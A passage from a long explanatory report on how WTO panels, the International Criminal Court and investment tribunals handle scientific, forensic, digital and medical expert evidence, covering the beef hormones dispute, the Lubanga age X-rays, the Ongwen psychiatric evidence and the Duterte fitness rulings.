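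This is gentler than the cross-examination that party-appointed experts face, but these experts did not work for either side. The governments also knew exactly what the scientists had told the panel and could respond to it.

In its April 2022 report, the panel largely sided with Mexico and found that Costa Rica's risk assessment lacked a sufficient scientific basis (Shields, 2022, *WTO panel largely backs Mexico in row with Costa Rica over avocados*, Reuters). After closely examining the assessment's sources, the panelists concluded that several did not qualify as legitimate science. They also faulted Costa Rica for leaving out economic factors, such as the likely loss of production if the viroid took hold.

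Under its procedure, the panel put the experts' replies and the transcript in the record but did not annex them to its published report, so outsiders can see less of the evidence than the parties could. In an earlier dispute, described below, the panel did annex this kind of material, so anyone could check how it had used what the scientists said. Since both methods cost about the same, there seems little reason not to publish.

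### How often panels do this

By May 2012, Marceau and Hawkins counted at least 13 disputes in which panels had consulted individual scientists, out of 206 that had reached a sitting panel. The WTO numbers each complaint separately, so the three complaints about Europe's handling of genetically modified crops count as three disputes. Grouping the complaints by subject reduces the 13 to nine, of which seven were about food, animals or plants. The other two were the shrimp case and a French ban on asbestos.

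Panels have since consulted scientists in at least five more disputes, which brings the total to at least 18. These five concerned India's import restrictions over bird flu, American restrictions on Argentine beef, Russia's ban on European pigs, restrictions on Mexican avocados, and South Korea's restrictions on Japanese seafood after the Fukushima accident. In the Korean case, according to Third World Network, the panel consulted several scientific experts and international organizations.

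No panel had set up an expert review group by August 2022, and the WTO's digest, current to December 2024, mentions none since. Panels have had little reason to use them. In the first hormones case, the panel preferred individual experts because it wanted to hear a range of opinions. A group has to produce one report, and its members may compromise in ways that hide the disagreements panelists most need to see. On appeal in 1998, the Appellate Body confirmed that a panel can consult scientists individually and draw up its own procedure with the parties, without following Appendix 4. Consulting individuals is also cheaper and quicker, though it has sometimes doubled the length of a case.

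Panels are much less open about consulting economists. They consult economists on the WTO's own staff and, according to Marceau and Hawkins, do not mention it in their published reports. The staff have an official duty to support panels, so this is less irregular than a judge privately consulting an outside academic, but the parties cannot respond to advice they never see. Critics cited in the same article want panels to appoint independent economists openly, as they do with biologists.

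### Questions the experts may not answer

Good experts often see better arguments than the ones the parties have made. In Japan – Agricultural Products II (1999), the Appellate Body had to decide whether a panel could use such an argument. Japan required foreign growers to fumigate fruit against the codling moth and to prove separately for each variety that the treatment worked. The United States objected to the separate tests. The panel's experts suggested that it might be enough to measure how much of the gas each variety absorbed. The panel adopted this idea as a less restrictive alternative and found that Japan had broken the agreement by not using it.

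The United States had never proposed that alternative, and the Appellate Body reversed the finding. It held that a panel may use experts to understand and evaluate the evidence and arguments, but "not to make the case for a complaining party". Japan still lost because it did not have enough scientific evidence for its testing rule.

The same distinction would have answered the Maldives' objection to an expert in its case against Mauritius. Under it, a panel can still ask questions before a complainant has made a convincing initial case. In a dispute over Canadian aircraft subsidies, the Appellate Body pointed out that a panel may need more information to decide whether a party has made such a case.

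Experts are also not allowed to answer the legal question. In Australia – Apples, a case New Zealand brought that ended in 2010, the panel asked its experts whether Australia could protect itself adequately by accepting only mature apples without symptoms of disease. The Appellate Body had reservations about this question because "adequately" meant achieving the level of protection Australia had chosen, and the panel itself had to rule on whether this measure would do so. The experts could estimate how much risk such apples would carry, and the panel then had to compare that estimate with Australia's chosen level.

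The separation between the scientists' role and the panel's is less clear than it sounds. If a government has promised its farmers a very low level of risk, a scientist who calls the remaining risk negligible has nearly decided the case. But the separation still forces the panel to work out for itself what the government's chosen level of risk means, and to explain its reasoning on that point.

The Appellate Body was less strict when a panel sought help interpreting a standard. In the bird flu dispute, India complained that the panel had asked the World Organisation for Animal Health to explain its code of standards, which India considered a matter of legal interpretation. The Appellate Body found no error because neither article 13 nor article 11.2 limits a panel to scientific questions when it consults an organization.

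### When the experts are not independent

The long dispute over hormones in beef shows what can go wrong when a panel picks the wrong scientists. The European Communities, the European Union's forerunner in trade cases, had banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The United States and Canada won a ruling against the ban in 1998. According to the WTO's *United States* (2008), the Appellate Body accepted that the European studies showed a general risk of cancer from the hormones, but found that they did not address the specific risk from eating treated meat. When Europe kept the ban, the two countries suspended trade concessions in retaliation.

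Europe commissioned more research and in 2003 adopted a new directive that banned one hormone, oestradiol-17β, permanently and the other five provisionally. In November 2004 it complained that the United States and Canada were still retaliating even though it had now complied. To decide the case, known as Continued Suspension, the panel examined whether the new scientific assessments supported the new ban.

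The panel consulted six scientists and three international organizations, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Comments of the United States on the Responses of the Scientific Experts* (2006). One of the organizations was the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives, which advises two United Nations agencies on food safety and had evaluated the same hormones. The European assessment questioned the committee's evaluations and stated that it would not follow them. Yet two of the six scientists, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, had helped make those evaluations.

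The panel had therefore asked two people to help it judge an attack on their own work. In June 2006, the European side complained that Boisseau's definitions of the hormones ignored the progress in toxicology since the committee's older reports, according to comments printed in the WTO's *Report of the Panel* (2017). A scientist with no connection to the committee might have given the same definitions, but nobody could be sure that loyalty to the committee hadn't influenced Boisseau's.

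The panel had thought that the two men's experience would help it understand the committee's work. In 2008, it again found against the European ban. On appeal, the USTR argued that the panel had consulted scientists exhaustively and had once more found no scientific basis for the ban.

In October 2008 the Appellate Body held that the panel had denied Europe due process and failed in its duty to make an objective assessment by consulting the two scientists. The test was whether there were "justifiable doubts" about an expert's independence or impartiality, judged from the expert's declaration, information from the parties and anything else available. Europe did not have to prove actual bias. The Appellate Body reasoned that experts can have a large influence on a decision, so a biased expert compromises the panel's impartiality.

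This finding only partly explains why the panel's conclusions were overturned, though lawyers often cite it as the reason. As Marceau and Hawkins point out, the Appellate Body did not automatically reverse everything the two scientists had influenced. It noted that their testimony would be hard to separate from the rest of the panel's analysis. It then considered Europe's other complaints, found that the panel had also reviewed the science in the wrong way, and reversed the findings on all six hormones.

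The Appellate Body could not send the case back to the panel, because the WTO's rules do not provide for that. It also could not decide the scientific questions itself, because it lacked sound findings of fact. After four years, there was still no valid ruling on whether the 2003 ban had enough science behind it, and the American and Canadian retaliation remained lawful in the meantime. No later panel answered the question, since the governments eventually settled over beef quotas. The panel might have avoided this outcome by spending a few more weeks on its search for experts.

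Some specialists fear that strict independence rules leave panels with mediocre experts. Marceau and Hawkins quote the trade lawyer Joost Pauwelyn, who observed that the best people in a field have usually published views on it, so the party they disagree with will object to their appointment. The panel may then end up with people who have never taken a position. The pay is also low, and experts apparently accept the work mostly for prestige.

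The worry is fair, but the 2008 ruling is narrower than that. The problem with Boisseau and Boobis was that they had helped produce the evaluations one party was challenging, not that they had opinions about hormones. The panel did not need them to explain those evaluations because it was already consulting the committee, and everyone would have understood the committee's answers as a defence of its own work. Pauwelyn's suggestion of three experts for each scientific field would also reduce the harm from a single bad choice.

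WTO members now have no working appeal over a panel's use of experts. Panama appealed in January 2025 after losing a dispute with Costa Rica over fruit, dairy and meat. It acknowledged in its notice of appeal, the WTO's *Panama* (2025), that no Appellate Body members were available. The appeal still blocked the panel's report. Panama's complaints did not concern experts, but a complaint that an expert was biased would have had the same effect, whether or not it had merit.

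### Must the panel decide which scientists are right?

The Appellate Body's other criticism in 2008 was about the standard of review. In the first hormones appeal, it had already held that a panel should neither redo the risk assessment from scratch nor simply accept the government's conclusion. The Appellate Body also held that a government acting responsibly may rely on a minority view from a qualified and respected source.

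In that first case, George Lucier, a scientist advising the panel, offered one such view in Europe's favour. He estimated that one in every million women alive in North America and Europe would get breast cancer from eating meat treated with oestrogens as prescribed. The Appellate Body gave the estimate little weight because it did not come from studies of hormone residues in meat. A minority opinion was acceptable in principle, but it had to rest on research into the risk in question.

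In practice, panels still tended to decide the scientific question themselves, with their experts' help, and then hold the government to their answer. In a case that ended in 2003, Japan defended restrictions it had placed on American apples because of fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. The panel concluded from the evidence and its experts' advice that the fruit was very unlikely to spread the disease. Japan argued on appeal that the panel should have favoured the importing country's approach to the evidence, but the Appellate Body disagreed.

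In Continued Suspension, the Appellate Body changed what panels must decide when they review a risk assessment. It held that a panel need not determine whether the assessment is correct, only whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support it. The panel first identifies the scientific basis for the measure, which may be a minority view. It then checks that this basis comes from a qualified and respected source and that specialists would accept it as legitimate science. Third, it asks whether the government's reasoning from that evidence is objective and coherent. Finally, it considers whether the assessment's results sufficiently justify the restriction.

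The panel in the hormones case surveyed its experts' opinions and sided with the majority, or with whichever opinion seemed most thorough. The Appellate Body thought this came too close to making the panel's own risk assessment. In its view, experts should help a panel with narrower questions, such as whether other toxicologists would accept a study's method or whether the study's conclusion follows from its data, rather than say whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

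The new test is still demanding, as Australia found in the apples case. Its analysts had assigned a probability to each step by which a disease might arrive on imported fruit. They gave a "negligible" event a chance between zero and one in a million, with every value in that range equally likely, so the average was one in two million. If a country imports 100 million apples a year, an event with that chance of occurring for each apple would happen about 50 times a year. After hearing its experts, the panel found that this method overstated the risk, and the Appellate Body upheld its conclusion that the assessment was flawed. Judges could see that 50 events a year did not fit the word "negligible" without deciding the true probability.

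Panels defer to the importing country only on its risk assessment. A complainant can argue that a different measure would protect that country just as well with less harm to trade, and in Australia – Apples the Appellate Body held that a panel must assess that argument for itself. The panel in the Panama case did so and found that Panama could have allowed the Costa Rican imports subject to conditions instead of banning them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Panama Restrictions on Costa Rican Ag Violates WTO Rules Dispute Panel Says* (2024).

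Even there, the government chooses the level of protection that must be met. South Korea had defined its target for radioactivity in food partly by a numerical dose limit and partly in words, as the level found in an ordinary environment and as low as reasonably achievable. The panel concluded that testing for caesium would be enough to meet the target. In 2019 the Appellate Body reversed that conclusion because the panel had effectively considered only the number. As in the hormones case, the reversal did not establish that the restrictions were lawful.

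The second qualification is that, under article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, a government can adopt a temporary restriction when the scientific evidence is insufficient for a proper risk assessment. The government must use the information available, seek more and review the restriction within a reasonable time. Europe relied on this rule for five of the six hormones. The panel held that where the evidence had once been sufficient, a government needed a "critical mass" of new evidence before it could call the evidence insufficient. The Appellate Body found this test too rigid, because new studies can cast doubt on a risk assessment without overturning the whole field.

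One argument for deferring to governments is that trade lawyers and diplomats who side with the majority of six scientists are no more likely to be right than a national food agency with a staff of toxicologists. Governments also answer to the people who bear the risk, and sometimes have to act before scientists reach a consensus. A panel is also less likely to hand the decision to its experts if they only have to test the quality of a government's reasoning.

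The main argument against this test is that governments have reasons to exaggerate risks. Mexico told the avocado panel that Costa Rican production had grown by more than 900 per cent since the restrictions began, and argued that the restrictions were meant to protect local growers. A government that wants to protect an industry can often find a respectable scientist to support it. The test may also favour countries with well-staffed agencies, which could make a weak case look coherent, while a small plant health service might document a valid concern badly.

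The outcomes so far do not suggest that deference lets governments impose whatever restrictions they like. Australia lost under the new test in 2010, and Costa Rica lost in 2022 after a panel closely examined its sources. These cases are a skewed sample, since governments mostly bring complaints they expect to win, and a restriction that looks defensible may never reach a panel. Still, panels can use the test to catch bad reasoning, which is what lay panelists with good experts can reasonably hope to do. The test's weakness is that a panel will uphold an assessment that is coherent and respectable but wrong, and only later science can correct it.

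### Evidence that a government will not hand over

Experts can only assess the evidence that reaches the panel, and one party may hold some of the most important evidence. Under article 13, governments "should" respond promptly and fully when a panel asks for information. In the late 1990s, Brazil accused Canada of subsidizing exports of regional jets. Canada refused to give the panel financing details for one sale, and argued on appeal that it had no legal duty to provide them. The Appellate Body disagreed, holding that "should" in article 13 created an obligation, although in ordinary English it might sound like advice.

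If a party withholds evidence it could have produced, a panel can draw a conclusion against it, called an adverse inference. The Appellate Body confirmed this power in the aircraft case. It regarded the inference as a matter of logic rather than a punishment, because a party that hides a document probably has a reason.

Brazil did not benefit from this, because the panel had declined to infer that the missing documents would have hurt Canada's case. The Appellate Body remarked that it might well have drawn the inference itself, but it left the panel's decision alone. In a similar dispute in 2000, over US limits on wheat gluten imports, the United States withheld confidential business data. The Appellate Body called such a refusal an important fact that a panel must take into account, yet did not overturn the panel's decision to draw no adverse inference. These rulings give panels a strong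 power to draw adverse inferences but also a great deal of freedom not to, so a government with damaging documents could reasonably risk withholding them.

Panels have limited freedom to decline to seek information. In a dispute over American support for Boeing, the panel refused a European request to seek information held by the United States, and in 2012 the Appellate Body ruled that this was a failure to assess the facts objectively. Panels have to consider who has the information, whether the other side can get it any other way, why the holder has not produced it, and whether the panel is likely to need it to decide fairly.

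Confidentiality is a common and often legitimate reason for refusing to give a panel information. A panel must not reveal confidential information without authorization, and it can adopt special procedures to protect it. But it won't accept every condition. In an arbitration over American copyright law, a collecting society provided some figures on condition that its lawyers could first check any public document for leaks. The arbitrators realized that this might include their own award, so they refused the condition and did without the figures.

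The panel in the dispute over Australia's plain packaging for cigarettes had more success in obtaining data. Ukraine and the Dominican Republic had filed commissioned studies on the effects of the packaging, and Australia wanted the raw data to test them. It had tried and failed to get the data behind Ukraine's studies from the private companies that collected it. The panel agreed that Australia needed a fair chance to check the claims, adopted procedures to protect sensitive information, and asked Ukraine for the datasets. Ukraine provided them in November 2014 with some of the computer code, and sent more of the code over the next few weeks. The Dominican Republic also handed over data at the panel's request.

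The panel also rejected Australia's argument that it could not request the data behind a study published in a peer-reviewed journal. But for the time being, it turned down requests from Ukraine and the Dominican Republic for the data behind studies that Australia relied on, because the two countries had not shown that they had first asked the researchers, whose contact details were in the articles.

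## How does the International Criminal Court test forensic, digital and medical evidence?

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has a prosecutor who collects evidence, often in a country still at war, whereas a trade panel has to ask governments for the evidence it lacks. The ICC's judges must decide whether one person committed a crime, which is harder than deciding whether a government's reasoning is sound. They must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt about any fact the crime depends on.

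### What changes in a criminal trial

The prosecutor has the burden of proof, but the Rome Statute also requires the prosecutor to look for evidence of innocence as thoroughly as for evidence of guilt, and to give the defence anything that may help it. These duties matter a great deal for technical evidence because the prosecutor usually gets to the scene, the phone records and the witnesses first.

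The court's rules give judges wide discretion over evidence. Article 69 lets them exclude an item after weighing what it proves against the harm it might do to a fair trial. Rule 63 lets them assess all evidence freely and bars them from making corroboration a legal requirement. In the court's first trial, the judges ruled on the admissibility of evidence as the parties offered it. Several later chambers (panels of judges) have accepted nearly everything the parties formally submit and left relevance, authenticity and weight until the judgment. The Appeals Chamber approved this approach in 2018. It avoids arguments over exhibits that turn out not to matter, but a defence lawyer may not learn until the verdict which of several thousand items the judges gave weight to.

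### How experts come in

Regulation 44 of the Regulations of the Court gives the court several ways to find experts. The Registrar, who runs the court's administration, keeps a list of experts that both sides and the judges can use. The January 2024 list includes specialists in DNA, psychiatry, plastic surgery, food security and "creative reparations" (ICC, 2024). Judges may also hear experts who are not on the list, as they made explicit in a 2016 amendment (Diplomat Magazine, *ICC judges amend the Regulations of the Court*, 2016).

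A chamber can order joint instruction, in which both sides put their questions to one expert. A side that dislikes the report can ask permission to instruct another expert. The chamber can also instruct an expert on its own initiative and set the subject of a report, the number of experts and the deadlines. Even so, the parties appoint most experts in ICC trials.

The Appeals Chamber defines an expert as someone whose specialized knowledge, skill or training can help the judges with a disputed technical issue. According to the ICC's *The Prosecutor vs. Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026), an appeal judgment on detention, each chamber decides who qualifies as an expert and how reliable their report is. The definition covers credentials but sets no standard for the expert's method.

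### Estimating the age of child soldiers

Thomas Lubanga led a militia in Ituri, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. The prosecutor charged him with conscripting and enlisting children under 15, and using them to fight, between September 2002 and August 2003. The case therefore depended on the recruits' ages, but the civil administration in Ituri barely functioned and birth records were hard to get.

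The prosecution relied on X-rays of the bones and teeth of nine young witnesses, taken in late 2007 and January 2008. Two French forensic doctors, Catherine Adamsbaum and Caroline Rey-Salmon, studied the images, focusing mainly on the left wrist and hand, where bones mature in a fairly regular order. The defence attacked the method in cross-examination. International Justice Monitor's *Defence Questions Age Experts* reports that Rey-Salmon admitted the X-rays were of poor quality and that the dental images alone could not have given an age. Both doctors said that American researchers had developed the bone technique in the 1940s from people of European origin, that they themselves knew of no equivalent for African populations, and that poor nutrition or disease could distort the result. They still thought it was the best technique available and could estimate age to within a year.

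A year is a large error when the legal cutoff is a child's fifteenth birthday, and the X-rays were also taken about five years too late. The ICC's trial judgment (2012) recorded that the experts put one witness at 19 or older in December 2007, which meant the witness was born before December 1988. The witness would therefore have been at least 13 years and nine months old when the charged period began, and could have been 14 or 17. The estimate couldn't prove that the witness had been under 15, but it contradicted the witness's claim to have been born in 1989. Two others said they were born in 1991, but the experts put their births before December 1988 and December 1989. The prosecution asked the judges to rely on both the witnesses and the experts.

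The judges accepted the X-ray method as valid but said it should be used with care, because it measures biological rather than chronological age and its margin of error is uncertain. They were more critical of the prosecution. One of its investigation leaders had wanted a forensic expert at the start, in 2004, but the office's executive committee thought the children's own statements were enough. Investigators did not check the registers of the schools the children said they had attended, partly for fear of exposing them to the militias. The same investigation leader believed that children were not on the electoral commission's lists, but the defence produced commission documents naming four of the witnesses. Lawyers for the victims replied that almost anyone could get an electoral card with false details. The judges nevertheless held that the failure to check the children's histories had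 "significantly undermined" some of the prosecution's evidence.

The chamber did not rely on any of the nine. It also found that some local intermediaries who introduced witnesses to investigators might have encouraged them to lie. It convicted Lubanga on other testimony and on video of his bodyguards and recruits, counting only children who were clearly under 15.

This reasoning makes sense for a child who looks ten, and it avoids false precision. But the judges scrutinized the X-rays much more strictly than their own visual estimates of age. At the appeal hearing, Lubanga's lawyer Catherine Mabille argued that physical appearance could not establish age beyond reasonable doubt, as International Justice Monitor reported. Two of Lubanga's former bodyguards testified that they had been 18 and 19 when they joined. A majority of the Appeals Chamber confirmed the conviction in 2014. Judge Anita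 Ušacka dissented, arguing that the allegations about the nine witnesses had shaped the whole trial and that the crimes were not proved beyond reasonable doubt.

### Proving that a video or data file is genuine

Judges need to know where and when a video from the internet was filmed, and whether anyone has altered it since.

Investigators start with the person who filmed the video or first posted it, who can ideally testify. They then check the metadata, the details that a device stores with a file, such as the time of recording and sometimes the coordinates. Social media platforms commonly strip metadata from uploads, and anyone with the right software can edit it. Geolocation is often more useful. An analyst matches buildings, hills or road junctions in the picture to satellite images, and may use shadows to estimate the time of day.

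The investigators also keep a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has handled the file since it was collected. They usually compute a hash, a short code that will change if anyone changes the file. A matching hash shows that the file in court is the one the investigators collected, but it doesn't show that the video is genuine, so corroboration is important. A second video from another angle, a medical record or a witness who doesn't know about the video can confirm the event.

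The court's rules don't prescribe checks on the authenticity of recordings. In 2010, the judges trying two Congolese militia leaders, Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo, admitted recordings only with evidence that they were original and intact and, where it mattered, evidence of their date or place. Chambers that leave authenticity until the judgment treat it as one factor in how much weight to give an item. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, issued in 2020, gives investigators a professional standard but doesn't bind the judges.

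The best-known use of geolocation at the ICC, in the case against Ahmad Al Faqi Al Mahdi, faced almost no opposition. Al Mahdi helped direct the destruction of nine mausoleums and a mosque door in Timbuktu, Mali, in 2012, while armed groups held the city. Analysts compared satellite images from before and after the attacks, and matched the settings of online videos and photographs to particular shrines. SITU Research, a New York firm, used this material to build an interactive map that let the judges move from a satellite view of a site to footage of men destroying it. Al Mahdi himself explained the attacks in some of the footage.

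Al Mahdi pleaded guilty in 2016. The judges still had to satisfy themselves that the evidence supported his admission, and found that it did, but the defence had no reason to cross-examine the analysts. The case therefore shows how clearly digital evidence can present an event to judges, but little about how well it withstands challenge. The case against Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, could have tested this. ICC judges issued a warrant for his arrest in 2017, based largely on execution videos posted online, and a second in 2018, after a forensic examination of another video had found no sign of manipulation. Gunmen killed him in 2021, before any trial.

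### Phone records, money transfers and Facebook

Digital records were strongly contested in the case against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a former Congolese vice-president, and four associates, including the lead lawyer in his war crimes trial. The prosecutor accused them of bribing and coaching defence witnesses in that trial.

The evidence consisted largely of records that companies and prisons make routinely. Call logs showed who had contacted whom and when. Western Union records showed money going to witnesses or their relatives, in one instance to a witness's wife shortly before the witness testified. Dutch authorities had intercepted some of the lawyers' calls, and the detention centre had recorded Bemba's. The records were strongest in combination, because a payment followed by a recorded conversation about the testimony is hard to explain innocently, while call logs and transfer records alone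 don't show what was discussed or what the money was for.

The defence challenged nearly every part of the evidence. It disputed the translations and the prosecution's reading of phrases such as "the colours", which the judges took as code for improper dealings with witnesses. In some detention centre recordings the two speakers' voices were out of sync, and the judges said they had relied on these only where the meaning was still clear. A Western Union employee explained how to read the company's tables. The prosecution also filed photographs from Facebook to show that certain people knew each other, and the defence objected that nothing authenticated them. The judges had little need to settle that dispute, because the case rested mainly on the phone and payment records.

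The defence's best argument was about privacy, because the prosecutor had obtained the Western Union records through Austria, where a court later held that the orders for them had been unlawful. The ICC excludes evidence gathered in breach of human rights only if the breach casts substantial doubt on its reliability or if admitting it would seriously damage the integrity of the proceedings. The judges accepted that there was a breach but kept the records. Nobody seriously suggested that the illegality had made the figures wrong, so the decision is defensible on accuracy, but it gives prosecutors less reason to be careful about how they obtain evidence. The chamber convicted all five men in October 2016, and the Appeals Chamber upheld most of the convictions in 2018. The 2018 judgment also approved leaving questions of authenticity to the end.

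### Cyber-enabled crime and AI-made forgeries

The prosecutor's office published a draft policy on cyber-enabled crimes for consultation in March 2025 and the final version on 3 December 2025. The American Society of International Law describes it as the first major policy response by an international prosecuting authority to the effect of new technologies on its work. The policy creates no new crimes. Digital Watch's *International Criminal Court (ICC) issues policy on cyber-enabled crimes* explains that it sets out how digital conduct can amount to existing ones, such as war crimes, and that it also covers collecting and assessing evidence.

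The policy discusses forgery mainly as an offence against the administration of justice, a category that already covers bribing witnesses and presenting false evidence. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, gives examples from the policy, such as altering or deleting digital records, or trying to intimidate a court official with invented evidence of wrongdoing or a damaging deepfake. The court's own systems are also at risk, since the court suffered a serious cyberattack in 2023.

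Under the policy, the prosecutor may pursue forgers, but the policy doesn't explain how to recognize a forgery, and it can't bind judges. No ICC chamber appears to have decided a serious dispute over whether a video was made by AI. Such a dispute will be harder than the ones above, because image generators can produce a scene with the right landmarks and a forger can add plausible metadata. Geolocation and metadata will then prove less than they did in 2016, and much will depend on finding the person who filmed the video or independent evidence of the same event. It is just as likely that a defendant shown in a genuine video will claim that AI made it, and the prosecution will have to remove any reasonable doubt this raises.

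### Rival psychiatrists in the Ongwen case

The Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, abducted Dominic Ongwen as a boy, and he rose to command one of its brigades. At his trial the defence argued that he had been mentally ill when the crimes took place, between 2002 and 2005. The Rome Statute excuses a person whose mental disease or defect destroyed the capacity to understand what they were doing, to know that it was unlawful, or to control it. The psychiatrists therefore had to judge what his mental state had been about ten years before any of them worked on the case.

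Two Ugandan psychiatrists, Emilio Ovuga and Dickens Akena, examined Ongwen in detention for the defence and diagnosed several illnesses, including depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and dissociative identity disorder. The prosecution called three experts, Catherine Abbo, Gillian Mezey and Roland Weierstall-Pust, who had not examined him and worked from records, the other experts' reports and evidence in the case. They criticized the defence experts' methods and did not find that illness explained his conduct.

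The judges sided with the prosecution's experts. They faulted Ovuga and Akena for mixing the roles of treating doctor and forensic expert, because a doctor has to trust a patient in a way that an independent examiner should not. They found that the two had not properly compared Ongwen's account with other sources or dealt with the possibility that he was exaggerating. They also considered testimony from people who had lived and fought alongside him, whose descriptions of his behaviour did not fit the diagnoses. The chamber concluded that he had not had a mental disease or defect at the time of the crimes, and convicted him of 61 crimes in February 2021. The Appeals Chamber upheld the convictions in 2022.

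The judges had a reason to prefer experts who had never met Ongwen. They needed to know about his mental state in 2002, and a witness who saw him planning attacks then can be better evidence than an interview in The Hague in 2016. A more serious weakness is that they had no independent opinion on his mental state in 2002. The chamber had appointed a Dutch psychiatrist, Joop de Jong, who also diagnosed mental illness, but it had asked him about Ongwen's current condition and treatment. It could have asked an expert of its own about the earlier period too. The Registrar's list still included a Ugandan psychiatrist named Akena in January 2024, so a place on the list does not show that judges have accepted a person's evidence.

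### The medical panel in the Duterte case

In the proceedings against Rodrigo Duterte, the judges did appoint experts to assess whether he was fit for trial. Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, is charged with crimes against humanity over killings in his "war on drugs". He came into the court's custody in March 2025, and in August his lawyers asked for an indefinite adjournment, saying that cognitive impairment made him unfit for trial. They had already filed reports by doctors they had chosen.

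The pre-trial judges postponed the hearing on the charges and ordered an independent examination. Flores Liera (2025) dissented, arguing that the judges should have rejected the request and continued with the hearing. The Registrar consulted both sides and drew up a shortlist that excluded anyone who had already worked for either of them. The parties commented on the shortlist, but the judges ignored the names they suggested adding. On 24 September 2025 the judges appointed three specialists, in neuropsychology, behavioural neurology and forensic psychiatry, and forbade the parties to contact them.

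The panel reported in December. Two members said unequivocally that Duterte was fit, and the third thought his condition might limit him but agreed that he could take part, according to JURIST's *ICC finds Philippines ex-president Duterte fit to stand trial* (2026). The defence said that the three experts' reasoning conflicted and asked to question them. PhilSTAR Life's *ICC says Rodrigo Duterte is fit for trial* reports that the prosecution accused Duterte of deliberately doing badly on the cognitive tests. Cross-examination is good at testing such claims, but the judges refused a hearing and found him fit on the written material in January 2026. His lawyer, Nicholas Kaufman, complained to GMA News that the defence had been denied the chance to present its own medical evidence. When the defence sought leave to appeal, the judges replied that they had not needed to explain why they accepted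 the panel's findings over those of the defence's doctors, according to The Star's *International Criminal Court rules Rodrigo Duterte fit to stand trial* (2026).

A related dispute did reach the Appeals Chamber. The defence had filed another report by its own doctors, arguing that Duterte's health made him unlikely to flee or to threaten witnesses. The pre-trial judges refused to consider it because it came from a party. In March 2026 the appeal judges found no error. They reasoned that the doctors had not examined Duterte again, that the risk of flight was a legal question that did not require medical expertise, and that the panel had already considered the defence's two earlier reports. They admitted that the pre-trial judges' reasoning on this point was "relatively sparse" but thought it sufficient.

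The trial judges who took over in the spring handled the matter better. On 12 June they reappointed the same panel, with instructions that the prosecution and defence had drafted together and the judges had adjusted. Under the test they applied, the accused must be able, "overall in a reasonable manner", to understand the conduct, purpose and possible consequences of the trial, instruct a lawyer and make a statement (Baldassini 2026, *Assessing psychiatric expert evidence at the ICC*). The defence wanted a stricter test that required the accused to understand the details of the evidence.

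Using the same panel let the experts compare Duterte's condition with what they had found months earlier, but it also meant asking them to revisit their own conclusion. The hormones dispute at the World Trade Organization raised a more serious version of this problem, because two scientists advised on criticism of evaluations they had helped to write. In September the defence asked for more tests, saying that the new assessment had not resolved its concerns (Millenas, *Duterte defense seeks more medical tests, challenges ICC experts findings*, 2026). The judges scheduled a courtroom hearing for 16 September on his fitness (AsiaOne, *Former Philippines leader Duterte due in ICC courtroom*, 2026).

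The judges found Duterte fit to stand trial on 28 September. The ICC's *Situation in the Philippines* (2026) says that the medical panel unanimously thought he could understand the charges and the evidence, follow the proceedings and instruct his lawyers. The judges ordered continuous monitoring of his health and will set sitting hours case by case. Duterte pleaded not guilty when the trial opened on 30 November, as AFP reported in *Duterte pleads not guilty at start of blockbuster ICC trial* (2026).

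### Do the judges need a test of reliability?

Baldassini argues that judges have very wide discretion over psychiatric evidence and use it inconsistently. Rule 135, which covers medical examinations, doesn't define fitness or specify how much weight the experts' conclusions deserve or whether the judges must hold a hearing. Chambers have filled the gaps case by case. Most of the earlier international cases that the trial judges cited in June had included a hearing, but there was none before the pre-trial decision on Duterte's fitness. Baldassini also points out that the judges claimed "exclusive responsibility" for deciding fitness but asked the doctors about a list of capacities that closely resembled the legal test.

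The complaint extends beyond psychiatry. In 2013, the judges in a Kenyan case against William Ruto and Joshua Sang asked whether a proposed witness was really an expert, whether the evidence would help them, whether it stayed within the expert's field, and whether it intruded on the judges' own task. These questions are sensible, but they don't directly address whether the expert's method works. United States federal judges have to consider that under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, which lists factors such as whether anyone has tested the method and how often it goes wrong. A judge applying *Daubert* to the Lubanga X-rays would have had to consider the unknown margin of error and the European reference population before letting the experts testify.

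The usual reply is that *Daubert* exists largely to protect juries from bad science, whereas ICC judges are professionals who give written reasons that an appeal court can review. They can hear a weak estimate and give it little weight, as the Lubanga chamber did. A strict admissibility test might also exclude evidence that is poor by laboratory standards but useful alongside other evidence, and better evidence may not be available in a war zone.

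This is a good answer on whether to admit evidence. It is less convincing on how much weight to give it, because free evaluation protects the accused only if the judges show how they evaluated the evidence. The Lubanga and Ongwen judgments explain their reasoning well enough for a reader to disagree with them on particular points. The pre-trial decisions on Duterte explain theirs much less well, even allowing that guilt was not at stake. The Ongwen judges heard the defence's doctors and then explained what was wrong with their methods. The Duterte pre-trial judges set the defence's doctors aside mainly because of who had hired them, a reason that would disqualify most experts who testify at the court's trials.

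Chambers could fix much of this without excluding any evidence by answering the same questions in writing about every important expert: what the method's known error is, whether it has been tested on people like those in the case, what the expert actually examined, and why the judges preferred this opinion to the opposing one.

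## How do investment tribunals settle technical questions and calculate damages?

Nearly every expert who appears before investment arbitrators is hired by the investor or the state. If arbitrators set experts aside for that reason, as the pre-trial judges did with Duterte's doctors, they would have almost no technical evidence left. Instead, they hear both sides' experts, decide whom to believe, and seldom ask for a third opinion. This works fairly well when they only have to decide whether a government had a sensible basis for a health rule, but less well when they have to calculate damages, because if one side's estimate is wrong, the other's may be wrong too.

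### Why the parties bring the experts

The parties to an investment case control more of the procedure than those in the other forums. Each usually names one of the three arbitrators, and together they pay the arbitrators' fees and other costs. Each side also has to prove the facts it relies on, so an investor claiming US$1 billion has to file a valuation with its claim, and the state needs someone to look for mistakes in it. Both sides have hired their accountants, engineers or geologists by the time the arbitrators have read the file.

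Once a state has lost on the law, usually only money is left to argue about. With hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, it makes sense for each side to spend a few million on experts. A court-appointed expert would add to the bill, and neither side could predict what that expert would report. Arbitrators also have reasons not to intervene. They depend on parties and law firms for future appointments, and a losing party can seek annulment of an ICSID award for a serious breach of basic procedure, so deciding a case on a theory that neither side has argued is risky.

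### Getting rival experts to narrow their differences

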